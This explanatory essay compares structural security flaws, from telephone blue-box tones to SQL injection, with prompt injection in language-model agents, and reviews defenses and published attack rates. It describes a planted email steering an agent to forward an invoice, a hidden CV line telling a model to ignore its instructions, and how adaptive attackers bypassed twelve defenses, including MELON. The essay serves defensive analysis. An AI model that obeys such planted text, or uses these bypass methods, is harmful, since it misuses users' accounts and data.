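# How industry handled structural security flaws, and what the record implies for AI agents

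## What is a structural security flaw, and how can cases be compared?

A structural security flaw is a weakness that follows from a system's design, so fixing one instance leaves the others in place. Most security flaws can be fixed individually. If a programmer forgets to check the password on one page of a website, for example, correcting that page's code removes the flaw. Telephone networks, databases, computer memory and processors have each had a structural flaw that the companies responsible lived with for years, and software agents that run on language models have one now.

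If an office manual has a misprint telling the clerk to pay every invoice twice, correcting the page fixes the error. The problem is harder to fix if the clerk carries out any instruction found in the in-tray, and the morning post lands in the same tray. Anyone who sends a letter can then give the clerk orders. If a swindler writes in green ink, the manager can tell the clerk to ignore green ink, but the next swindler will use blue. Keeping instructions in a separate tray that the post never reaches would end the problem, but it means changing how the office works.

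Software engineers have made a similar distinction for about two decades. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, chaired a workshop in 2003 and introduced the terms "bug" and "flaw" in an article about it. Peterson (2006) wrote in *Bugs and flaws*, a post to a secure coding mailing list, that programmers can and should fix a bug locally, while a flaw may need a countermeasure at another level of the system. In 2014 the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, launched the IEEE Center for Secure Design to shift some of the field's attention from finding bugs to identifying common design flaws.

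The line between programming errors and structural flaws is not always clear. In *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, attributes attacks on databases and memory to programming errors, because a careful coder can avoid them. It reserves "bad design decisions" for things like macros in office documents, where no coding rule would have helped. But CERT.at also says that coders shouldn't have to check the size of every memory write. When thousands of competent people make the same mistake, a tool that makes the mistake easy is a large part of the cause. Here, "structural" describes what it takes to eliminate the whole class of errors, regardless of who made the individual ones.

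### Vulnerabilities, fixes and disclosure

CERT/CC, a long-standing center that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behavior that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. A patch is a change that the software's maker, or vendor, releases to correct a vulnerability. A mitigation makes an attack less likely or less damaging without removing the flaw. A structural fix is a design change that makes a whole class of attack impossible.

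Everyday usage blurs the distinction between the last two. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), a handbook from an international forum of incident response teams, defines mitigation in much the same way, but uses "remediation" for any change that either removes a vulnerability or mitigates it. This broad definition is convenient for teams working to a deadline, but under it a vendor can truthfully report that a vulnerability has been remediated while the class of flaw behind it remains.

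Public records mostly track individual vulnerabilities. The CVE Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, a CVE, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. A second catalogue, CWE, names the classes of weakness behind these vulnerabilities. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, cites SQL injection as CWE-89 and prompt injection as CWE-1427.

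The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) include a rule that comes close to a working test for structural flaws and partly determines how many CVEs a class produces. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. Each known faulty implementation gets its own CVE if a secure way of using that functionality or specification exists; otherwise, the whole problem gets one. A count of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how serious a class is, since a mistake that thousands of programmers could have avoided produces many entries, while one that nobody could have avoided may produce only one. An entry also isn't evidence that a fix exists, because the rules call for an identifier either way. They also advise against treating the defeat of an "inherently imperfect" mitigation as a new vulnerability, with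 some exceptions.

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the vendor first and publishes later, on an agreed date. The embargo is the period in between, when those who know about the flaw keep it secret. CERT/CC reasons that disclosing a problem before there is a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. PortSwigger, a web security company, reported that much of the security community keeps to a 90-day timeline. Google's Project Zero team is the best-known example. FIRST asks for a "reasonable" period without specifying a number of days. Any such deadline makes most sense when a patch will be ready by the end of it, but with a structural flaw, the vendor may have only mitigations to ship when the embargo ends.

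### Agents and prompt injection

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, borrows the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop". The model reads its task, calls a tool such as a mailbox or a payment system, reads the result and calls another, until it finishes. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its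 previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This injection is indirect because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system, and the line reached the model in content the recruiter gave it to process. Where the model can also send mail or move money, David C would rather treat it as a confused deputy: a privileged program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them.

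### Two families of flaw

In the first family, which includes prompt injection, a system receives commands and content through the same channel and fails to keep them apart. Telephone engineers call this in-band signaling. Tones on the voice line controlled the old telephone network, so a caller who could make those tones could issue commands. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a database command written in the language SQL. In a buffer overflow, the classic memory error, input runs past the memory a program has set aside for it, and the processor executes the excess.

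Only some memory errors mix commands with content. A program that reads past the end of its allotted space and sends back what it finds there leaks data without running any of it as a command. Remedies for memory errors have had to cover these leaks as well as errors that let data run as commands, so some of their history isn't relevant to the mixing of commands and content.

Speculative execution is the only case in this history from the other family. A modern processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed and discards the results if they are not. The discarded work still leaves traces, such as which data is now in fast memory, and another program can detect them by timing its own operations. This timing is a side channel, an unintended source of information that reveals data the second program had no permission to read. The processor is working as its designers intended,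 and the leak results from the speed-up itself. Because the flaw doesn't involve content being passed off as a command, advice about separating the two doesn't help. The case is still a useful comparison for agents because in both, the flaw is tied to something customers want.

### The argument for a single root

In May 2024, Schneier argued in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, on the site Schneier on Security, that the flaws in the first family have one root, the mixing of data and commands. His first example is the telephone network. In the 1960s, a caller could get free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, and a plastic whistle from a cereal box made that tone. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but the general problem remained because commands still traveled along the same path as voices. Signaling System 7, a standard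 of the 1980s, fixed this by giving commands a separate channel. Schneier finds the same mixing in buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection. He concludes that defenders can block a particular prompt injection attack once they know about it, but that the supply of attacks is endless and there is no way to block them as a class.

Schneier acknowledges that the parallel doesn't extend to the remedy. The telephone company could separate the two paths, but nobody can yet do so inside a language model, which is designed to let what it reads change what it does. In 2024 Schneier expected that a researcher would someday manage it. The later essays are more pessimistic, though not entirely consistent. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, which Schneier and Raghavan published on Schneier on Security in January 2026, calls prompt injection an unsolvable problem in one passage.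 In another, they write that they don't know whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel could ever be immune, or how much of the problem comes from training.

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, though the two look similar at first. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, which gives engineers a boundary to enforce. A language model has no such boundary, so people who learned security by working on websites may expect a fix that won't come.

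The two positions differ less than they seem to. A shared cause would explain why blocking one trick after another has not ended any of these problems, and the record can test that claim, but it cannot assure us that the remedy will carry over to AI agents. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) mentions the telephone example only as an analogy and makes no claim about why engineers designed Signaling System 7. If the engineers had reasons other than fraud, the example is weaker evidence that attacks force a redesign.

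### Five comparison questions

Knowing a flaw's cause isn't enough to tell who will repair it or when, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case. Government agencies have begun to do something like this. CISA's *Categorically Unsafe Software* explains why the US cybersecurity agency presses manufacturers to eliminate entire classes of defect. *A method to assess forgivable vs unforgivable vulnerabilities*, from Britain's NCSC, goes further and grades them. Assured Intelligence (2025), a trade publication, reported that NCSC researchers score each class-level fix from one to three on cost, how widely people understand it and technical feasibility, then add up the scores. Under this method, a vulnerability is unforgivable if an "easy" fix would have prevented it.

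That scheme suits flaws with a known remedy. Structural flaws also raise questions about who has to cooperate and who has a reason to.

1. Does a structural fix exist, and what function does it cost? A parameterized query settles the structure of a database command before the program attaches any user input, and the database loses almost nothing by it. Switching off speculative execution would make processors slower. An agent that never acted on outside text would be safe from indirect injection and of little use for answering mail.

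2. How many parties must act? A company that owns its whole network can decide alone. FIRST wrote its handbook because earlier guidance mostly assumed one researcher and one vendor, whereas a flaw in a shared component affects the vendors who supply it, those who build on it and sometimes competitors with similar products. When one of them publishes a fix, it can expose the same hole in the others' products.

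3. Who bears the losses? A firm that loses its own money through a flaw has a plain motive to repair it. If the losses fall on customers, or on strangers whose records leak, the firm that could make the repair may see no hurry.

4. How fast can a change reach deployed systems? CERT/CC contrasts a Windows machine on a company network, which is comparatively easy to patch, with the home routers of a regional internet provider's customers. A doctor's desktop may get its update long before the MRI scanner down the hall, and a device on a pipeline in a remote forest may need a visit in person. Companies that host a language model can change it centrally, but the applications around it belong to many other firms.

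5. Can defenders detect or deter attackers? An industry can tolerate a flaw for a long time if the people who exploit it tend to get caught. David C advises operators of agents to log failed tool calls, on the ground that an attacker will probably need several tries. Deterrence looks harder when the attacker only has to leave text on a web page and wait.

The answers probably interact. A cheap fix that thousands of firms must each adopt could easily take longer to spread than an expensive one that a single company controls.

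### The limits of a few famous cases

Narisetty and colleagues tabulate flaws in the command-and-content family. Their table lists the measures that fixed buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser), and marks prompt injection as "open". They conclude from the fixed flaws that "detection lost and structure won". This may well be right for those flaws, but a flaw that has no structural fix, and that defenders contain year after year through detection, could not have appeared among the fixed ones.

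CERT.at has a longer list of cases, in which the flaws were less completely resolved. Microsoft kept macros in office documents but disabled them by default, allowed authors to sign them and introduced a document format that cannot contain them. Together, these changes are part structural fix and part mitigation. Windows shortcut files can still carry a short program, and the advice is to treat them with as much caution as any other program.

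Hindsight also makes cases hard to date, because anyone who already knows the outcome can choose dates that fit it. By David C's account, SQL injection first appeared in print in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, yet CISA names it among the classes of flaw that manufacturers should eliminate. Whether the repair took ten years or twenty, or is still unfinished, depends on the start and end dates chosen.

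Four historical cases are not enough to establish how often industries eliminate structural flaws, or how long it will take to eliminate the next one. No complete list of such flaws exists to sample from, and the cases are not independent, because engineers facing the later ones knew about the earlier ones. One counterexample is still enough to refute a general rule, such as the belief that a flaw disappears once a complete fix is available. The cases can also suggest mechanisms, such as a vendor delaying a repair because the damage fell on other people. Establishing whether the same thing happens with AI agents requires evidence about agents.

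## Why can language-model agents be steered by the text they read?

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, and no part of the model enforces a rule about who may give it instructions. Anyone who can put text in an email or web page that an agent reads may therefore be able to steer it.

### From an email to a tool call

An email assistant built on a language model receives text from three sources. The company that built the assistant writes a system prompt, which describes its job and the tools it may call. The user types a request. Whenever the assistant opens an email, the software around the model adds the email's text. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the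 process repeats with the longer sequence.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's request begins, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. But these tokens only change the probabilities of what the model writes next, as a heading or a change of tone would. A language model has no equivalent of an operating system's permission check, which runs each time a program tries to open a file and blocks the attempt if the program lacks permission.

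Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail. The model produces a line of text in a fixed format, which the software recognizes as a tool call to open the inbox. The software runs the call and adds the messages to the sequence. One message, from a stranger, is written like an office notice and says that company policy requires an assistant to forward the latest invoice to a records address before summarizing anything. The model then continues a sequence that contains both the user's request and the notice. If the most likely continuation is a call to the tool that sends mail, the model will probably produce that call. The software checks that the format is correct and sends the invoice from the user's own account. The model then writes the summary, and the user may not notice that the invoice was sent.

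The attacker hasn't broken into anything. The mail server delivered a message to its addressee, and the account had permission to send. The error was that the agent gave a sentence from the email the same authority as a sentence from the user. The tool call doesn't reveal this error, because it looks the same whoever's words led to it.

Successful injections often look more like routine office procedures than orders to ignore previous instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes several examples. In one, the attacker tells the model that company policy requires it to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. In another, the attacker presents inviting an outsider to the company's chat as a credential check that the user's request depends on. Reminding the model to stick to the user's task doesn't help much in these cases, because the harmful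 step looks like part of that task.

### How well models separate instructions from data

Some of this confusion appears even when nobody is attacking. Zverev and colleagues (2025) built a test for it, which *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on model architecture, also uses. The test has 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and a text to apply it to. The researchers add a probe, an unrelated instruction, to one part or the other and compare the model's outputs. For example, the task might be to translate a paragraph about gardening, and the probe might ask which day follows Monday. The model should answer the probe if it appears with the instruction, but translate it if it appears in the paragraph. A high score requires both behaviors, so a model can't get one by ignoring every probe.

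None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested separated instructions from data well. Rewording the prompts and training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. The probes were harmless and were not tuned to get past a defense, so the scores describe the models' default behavior rather than breach rates. The models were also several generations behind today's.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

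In December 2025 David C of the NCSC wrote that language models have no boundary between instructions and data because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Defenses can therefore only try to add a distinction that the model itself lacks.

This also makes the model harder to fix than most confused deputies. An ordinary confused deputy is a print service that can read every file on a company's computers. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file can ask the service to print it. A programmer can fix this by making the service check the employee's own permissions, because each request identifies its sender. An agent's tool call doesn't identify a sender in this way, because the model generates it from the whole sequence, which may include text from the developer, the user and many strangers. David C concludes that engineers can fix a classic confused deputy, but that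 a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful.

Designers should therefore assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. David C suggests that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it can't tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution.

### Defenses that act on the model or its input

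Developers still try to teach models the distinction. Training goes further than a firmly worded system prompt because it changes the model. Google DeepMind (2025) described how it "hardened" Gemini, its family of models. It used an automated system to generate indirect injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini further on these cases to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's request. Google DeepMind reported that attacks succeeded less often afterwards and that performance on ordinary tasks did not drop significantly.

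Other defenses change the model's input instead of the model itself. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to the difference. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last. Both require only a few extra lines in the prompt.

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks the text going in or out and flags anything that looks like an attack. Google protects Gemini with several layers, including detectors and a step that asks the user to confirm some actions. Detectors are appealing largely because a firm can add one without retraining anything. The crudest detectors block known phrases. David C warns against this approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

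Google says its layers of defense are meant to push attackers toward methods that are easier to detect or require more resources. That is a sensible aim for a mitigation, and it implies that some attacks will get through. The later discussion of parameterized queries covers a different approach, in which ordinary software outside the model enforces rules.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

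Most of these methods did very well in their inventors' tests. The inventors usually collected injections that had worked on earlier models and counted how many still worked. Nasr and colleagues, whose group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered this procedure flawed because a real attacker who fails will try something else. They tailored their attacks to the design of each of twelve published defenses.

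Their automated attacks follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate injections, runs them against the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. In another, the attacking model itself learns from each score. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand.

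| Defense | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
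| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives the model a hidden test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, they got past spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time and past MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model, so they are less directly relevant to injection.

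MELON is easier to bypass when the attacker knows how it works. It first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the model again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the same calls appear in the second run, the tool results must have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. Once the attacking program had a description of this scheme, it soon got around it by adding a note to the injected text that told any system that was only summarizing to disregard the instructions above. MELON then raised no alarm because the harmful call appeared only in the first run.

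The benchmarks differ from one defense to another, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it stronger than a detector at 90%. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. When attacking detectors, their program also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which few real attackers would. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 paper proposing new detection techniques, attributes such results to attackers who can see a model's internal calculations or the boundary of its decisions. It argues for combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, such as where a text came from or whether two models disagree about it.

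The contest weakens that argument for detectors. The human participants had limited information and feedback, but collectively they succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem, although they didn't test the combination that *Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes. They still think detectors are useful for stopping careless or opportunistic attackers. Zhan and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar result on a smaller scale, breaking eight defenses against indirect injection more than half the time.

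An attacker may not need to practice on the target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a setting in which the attacker tunes a malicious web page against one agent, then uses it on another without trying any attacks on the second agent first. Where this works, David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls is less useful, because the failures happen on a machine the defender never sees.

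### What repeated attempts add

The success rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can send a hundred emails. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model of late 2025, on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark for tool-using agents. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. With a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so the model did slightly better than the formula at ten and far better at a hundred.

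The most likely reason is that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rates would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly the reported results. Early successes would come from the easier cases, and once those had been broken, further attempts on the rest would fail. Three numbers can't rule out other explanations, though. Attempts on the same case may resemble one another, for example, so that one failure makes the next more likely. The calculation also doesn't show that the last 37% are safe, since the thousandth attempt or a cleverer attacker might succeed.

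The same pattern appears in Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In tests on a graphical interface, where the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% by the 24th. It was actually 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The setting an agent works in can evidently matter more than the model it runs on.

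Two systems with the same single-attempt attack success rate can carry very different risks. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of succeeding in every case, a persistent attacker will almost certainly succeed eventually in any of them. If attacks instead always succeed in 4.7% of cases and never in the rest, repeated attempts don't help the attacker, but a single working attack may succeed against every customer who uses the agent in that way. A published rate is more useful when it comes with the number of attempts and how much the rate varies between cases.

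### The rates that developers publish

Recent models resist injection much better than those of early 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports how often a single injection attempt succeeds against agents that operate a computer. With extended thinking, a setting in which the model works through a problem before acting, the rate fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview. In web browsing without safeguards, it fell from 80.41% to 0.68%, or one success in 148.

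Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the models in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it included. It also warned that the new model was in some respect more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

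OpenAI's figures have also improved. In an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). It failed on an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks, about 75 times the rate for direct ones. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Text that arrives through a tool is still the weak point, and an agent that reads other people's documents takes in a lot of it.

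This evidence doesn't support a ranking of companies. VentureBeat reported a developer's robustness score of 0.963 alongside a 31.5% attack rate from Anthropic, and explained why the two can't be compared directly. The first measured resistance to known attacks in a single setting. Anthropic's figure looks worse, but it came from a harder test that covered 129 browser environments and used an attacker that adapted in real time. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance but gave no figure.

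*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, is more useful for comparison because it gives every model the same kind of test. PromptArmor planted attacks in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and checked whether the agent leaked data, ran ransomware or changed systems without permission. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0%. The margins of error run from about 2 to 4 percentage points, so the order of the last two could easily be due to chance. The newer GPT-6.2 wasn't included. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and presents high success rates as a merit of its benchmark, which is a reason to read the figures as results for strong attacks, not typical ones.

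Indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests and 33.3% of the time in PromptArmor's. This ninefold difference comes from the choice of attacks, tasks and scoring, and it is larger than most of the differences between rival models. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on PromptArmor's test, which fits the trend in the companies' own figures. But Grok 4.5 still failed 91.4% of the time, so a business choosing an agent in 2026 can't assume that every current model resists these attacks as well as the best ones do.

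### Will it "never" be fixed?

The evidence about existing systems is fairly strong. Models take instructions and data in one sequence, none has an internal check on whose instructions to follow, and adaptive attackers have beaten defenses of every common type. The claim that this will always be true is a prediction. David C writes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be mitigated as properly as SQL injection. Schneier and Raghavan wrote in their 2025 essay that the problem might be unsolvable in today's models.

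A model that predicts the next token could still, in principle, learn to give no weight to commands in text marked as data. People who expect training to achieve this can point to the fall from 17.8% to 0.43%. Nasr and colleagues also offer some support. They note that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed, while generating new attacks throughout training made the classifiers robust, at least against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play to find injections, looks like a step toward training on new attacks.

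Other researchers would rather change the architecture. *ASIDE* applies a fixed rotation to the numerical representation of every data token, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. An attacker who imitates the wording of a system prompt still can't undo the rotation. But the model has to learn what the difference means, so the rotation gives training a clearer signal without guaranteeing that the model will ignore instructions in the data.

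Both replies leave open how to prove that a defense works. A parameterized query is safe because of how the database handles it, which an engineer can confirm by examining the design. The evidence that a trained model is safe consists of failed attacks, and as Nasr and colleagues note, an experiment can at most fail to show that a defense is broken. An attack success rate of 0.43%, or about one in 230 attempts, might be good enough for an assistant that sorts newsletters but would be alarming for an agent that makes payments.

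Better separation of instructions from data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads. Someone who asks an assistant to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email is asking it to take instructions from data. An agent that never followed instructions in emails couldn't do this task, and one that followed only those the user would want would have to rely on judgment, which attackers can try to mislead. The case against a complete fix inside the model therefore rests partly on what customers want from agents, which training can't change. On present evidence, much lower rates of successful attack look likely, but a guarantee from training alone does not.

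### Attacks outside the laboratory

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's attack success rates measure attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. The harm also depends on how many people plant injections, how often agents encounter them and what those agents can do, so a model with a 3% rate could be harmless in one business and ruinous in another.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. PromptArmor based the attacks in its 2026 benchmark on chains of steps that it says its threat intelligence team discovered in the real world. This suggests that the techniques are not purely academic. But finding a way to attack a product doesn't show that anyone has used it, and even an observed attack doesn't establish that a victim lost data or money. The same limits apply to the discovery of EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could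 send out a company's data without any action by the user.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The average doesn't show how many breaches it covers. It also depends on how investigators decided that an injection was the cause, which is hard when the tool call looks like any other and the company hasn't kept the text the model was reading.

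## How did the telephone network stop callers from sending its control tones?

AT&T's Bell System, which ran most of the telephone service in the United States, stopped callers from sending control tones by moving its commands from the voice lines to separate data links. The first link opened in May 1976, about fifteen years after the company found the first device that used the tones to make free calls. In the meantime, it relied on detecting and prosecuting fraud. The links ended this kind of fraud wherever they replaced the old equipment, but preventing fraud was only a small part of why the company built them.

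### How tones controlled a call

A trunk is a line between two switching offices that many callers use in turn, so the equipment at each end has to detect whether the line is free. *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes the Bell System's method for long-distance trunks. Each end sent the other a steady tone while the trunk was idle and stopped sending it when the trunk was in use. The first systems used a 1,600 Hz tone, and later ones used 2,600 Hz, a high whistle that an ordinary telephone line carries as easily as speech.

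*Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (Breen and Dahlbom, 1960) describes the rest of the sequence. To claim an idle trunk, the near office stopped its tone. The far office detected the silence, connected a register (a device that stores digits) and signaled that it was ready. The near office then sent the number, one burst of sound per digit. Each burst combined two of six tones between 700 and 1,700 Hz. For example, 700 and 900 Hz together meant 1, and 900 and 1,300 Hz meant 5. Two other pairs, KP and ST, marked the start and end of the number. When the person being called picked up, the far office stopped its own tone, and the originating office then started charging for the call.

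All of these signals used the same path as the conversation. The equipment recognized a command by its pitch and length, and could not check whether another office or a caller had produced it.

A blue box was a tone generator with 12 or 13 buttons. Kleinfield, in *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, a New York Times report from 1978, described how people used one. Combined with the signaling rules above, a typical call went like this:

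1. The caller dialed a toll-free number. The local office noted a free call and connected the caller to a long-distance trunk.
2. The caller played 2,600 Hz into the handset. The far office took this for the idle tone and dropped the toll-free call, but the local office kept the line open because the caller hadn't hung up.
3. The caller stopped the tone. The far office treated the silence as a new call and connected a register.
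4. The caller played KP, the digits of any number in the network, and ST. The far office put the call through.

The billing record showed only the toll-free call.

### Why the commands shared the voice path

The engineers knew that sounds on the line could imitate their signals, but they treated this as accidental and designed the receivers to resist it. Speech usually contains many frequencies at once, so a "guard" circuit in each receiver measured the energy at frequencies other than the signal's and used it to oppose the signal. In one series of observations, Weaver and Newell counted 69 false signals at 2,600 Hz. Speech caused 48 of them, faults and transients on the circuit caused 10, and an adult whistling caused two. The guard worked well against speech but was little use against someone who played a pure tone on purpose, because a pure tone has almost no energy at other frequencies.

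Sending commands in the voice band was cheap because it took no extra bandwidth and needed no changes to the lines. The amplifiers that boosted speech also boosted the signals, so the company had to install signaling equipment only at the two ends of a trunk. Breen and Dahlbom acknowledged that signaling outside the voice band would avoid interference from speech, but engineers would then have to justify the cost of the additional channels. Separate paths also meant that an office might set up a call on a trunk whose voice path was broken.

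The Bell System had tried both kinds of separation. Some of its transmission systems signaled at 3,700 Hz, just above the voice band. The equipment at each end was cheaper, but the arrangement made circuits harder to reroute and lacked the other advantages of in-band signaling, so the company designed in-band replacements. Earlier, in 1922, it had begun a trial in which telegraph circuits carried the signals for 240 trunks between New York and Philadelphia. According to *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Dahlbom and Ryan, 1978), these circuits stayed in service through the 1940s but spread to few other cities, because few routes had enough trunks to justify the cost and the mechanical parts were expensive to maintain. The Bell System adopted a separate channel across the long-distance network more than fifty years after the trial began.

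### How the method became public

The Bell System published the details of this flaw itself, so no outside researcher had to disclose it. History of Information, a reference site, repeats the common judgment that the 1960 paper "gave away the keys to the kingdom". The paper included a table of every tone pair, and anyone could buy that issue of the company's technical journal for $1.25.

Secrecy would probably have helped the company only for a short time, because the tones were audible on the line. Joe Engressia, a blind man with perfect pitch, could whistle 2,600 Hz accurately enough to make free calls, and owners of blue boxes phoned him so he could tune their devices by ear. Anyone who worked out the tones could also share them with others.

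The wider public learned about blue boxes from *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (Rosenbaum, 1971), an Esquire article about hobbyists who explored the telephone network and called themselves phone phreaks. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, who later founded Apple, read it and then built and sold blue boxes, raising $6,000. One of Rosenbaum's subjects started by showing off his box at parties and ended up taking orders for a manufacturer in Mexico (reprinted in The Stacks Reader's *The Blue Box Is Introduced*).

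### Detection and prosecution

Replacing the signaling equipment would take many years, so AT&T focused on catching the callers. Gum and Oxford's *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in AT&T's own magazine, describes how Bell Laboratories developed automatic units in the early 1960s to scan long-distance trunks for fraud, and stresses that privacy was a prime consideration. *What today's hackers owe phone phreaks*, an interview with the historian Phil Lapsley, gives a more critical account. It describes a program called Greenstar, which began in 1962, monitored the calls of millions of customers and stayed secret while prosecutions went ahead.

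These two descriptions are probably of the same program. A machine that checks every call on a trunk for suspicious tones monitors millions of people, even if it records very few of them. AT&T said in 1978 that it taped a small part of a call, as evidence, only once it was certain the call was fraudulent.

Billing records also helped identify callers who sent the tones. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony from the National Wiretap Commission's hearings in the 1970s, in which a lawyer for a Nevada telephone company explained that nobody has a reason to talk to an airline's toll-free information line for half an hour. The company put a recorder on a suspicious line, then passed the number to the FBI. Between April and October 1973 it passed on about 32 numbers, which led to five indictments. Prosecutors declined seven other cases, including one against a man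 whose wife used his homemade box once a week to call her mother.

Tracing the line was easier than proving who had used it. The FBI agent on the Nevada cases told the commission that his methods relied on reaching a house within minutes, and he couldn't imagine them working in a big-city apartment block. One suspect used only pay phones from which he could watch the door, and agents followed him for days before arresting him in a booth with two blue boxes. AT&T's attorney said the company had been involved in about a thousand cases in a decade and that identifying the caller was often very difficult.

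In 1976 police arrested 160 people for using these devices, and courts convicted 144 of them. The total number of users is unknown, so the high conviction rate is little guide to a caller's chance of getting caught. Punishment did not always stop repeat offenses. John Draper, the phone phreak known as Captain Crunch, received five years' probation after his arrest in May 1972 and went back to jail for toll fraud in 1977, as TechRadar recounted. A Pennsylvania court sentenced him again the following year.

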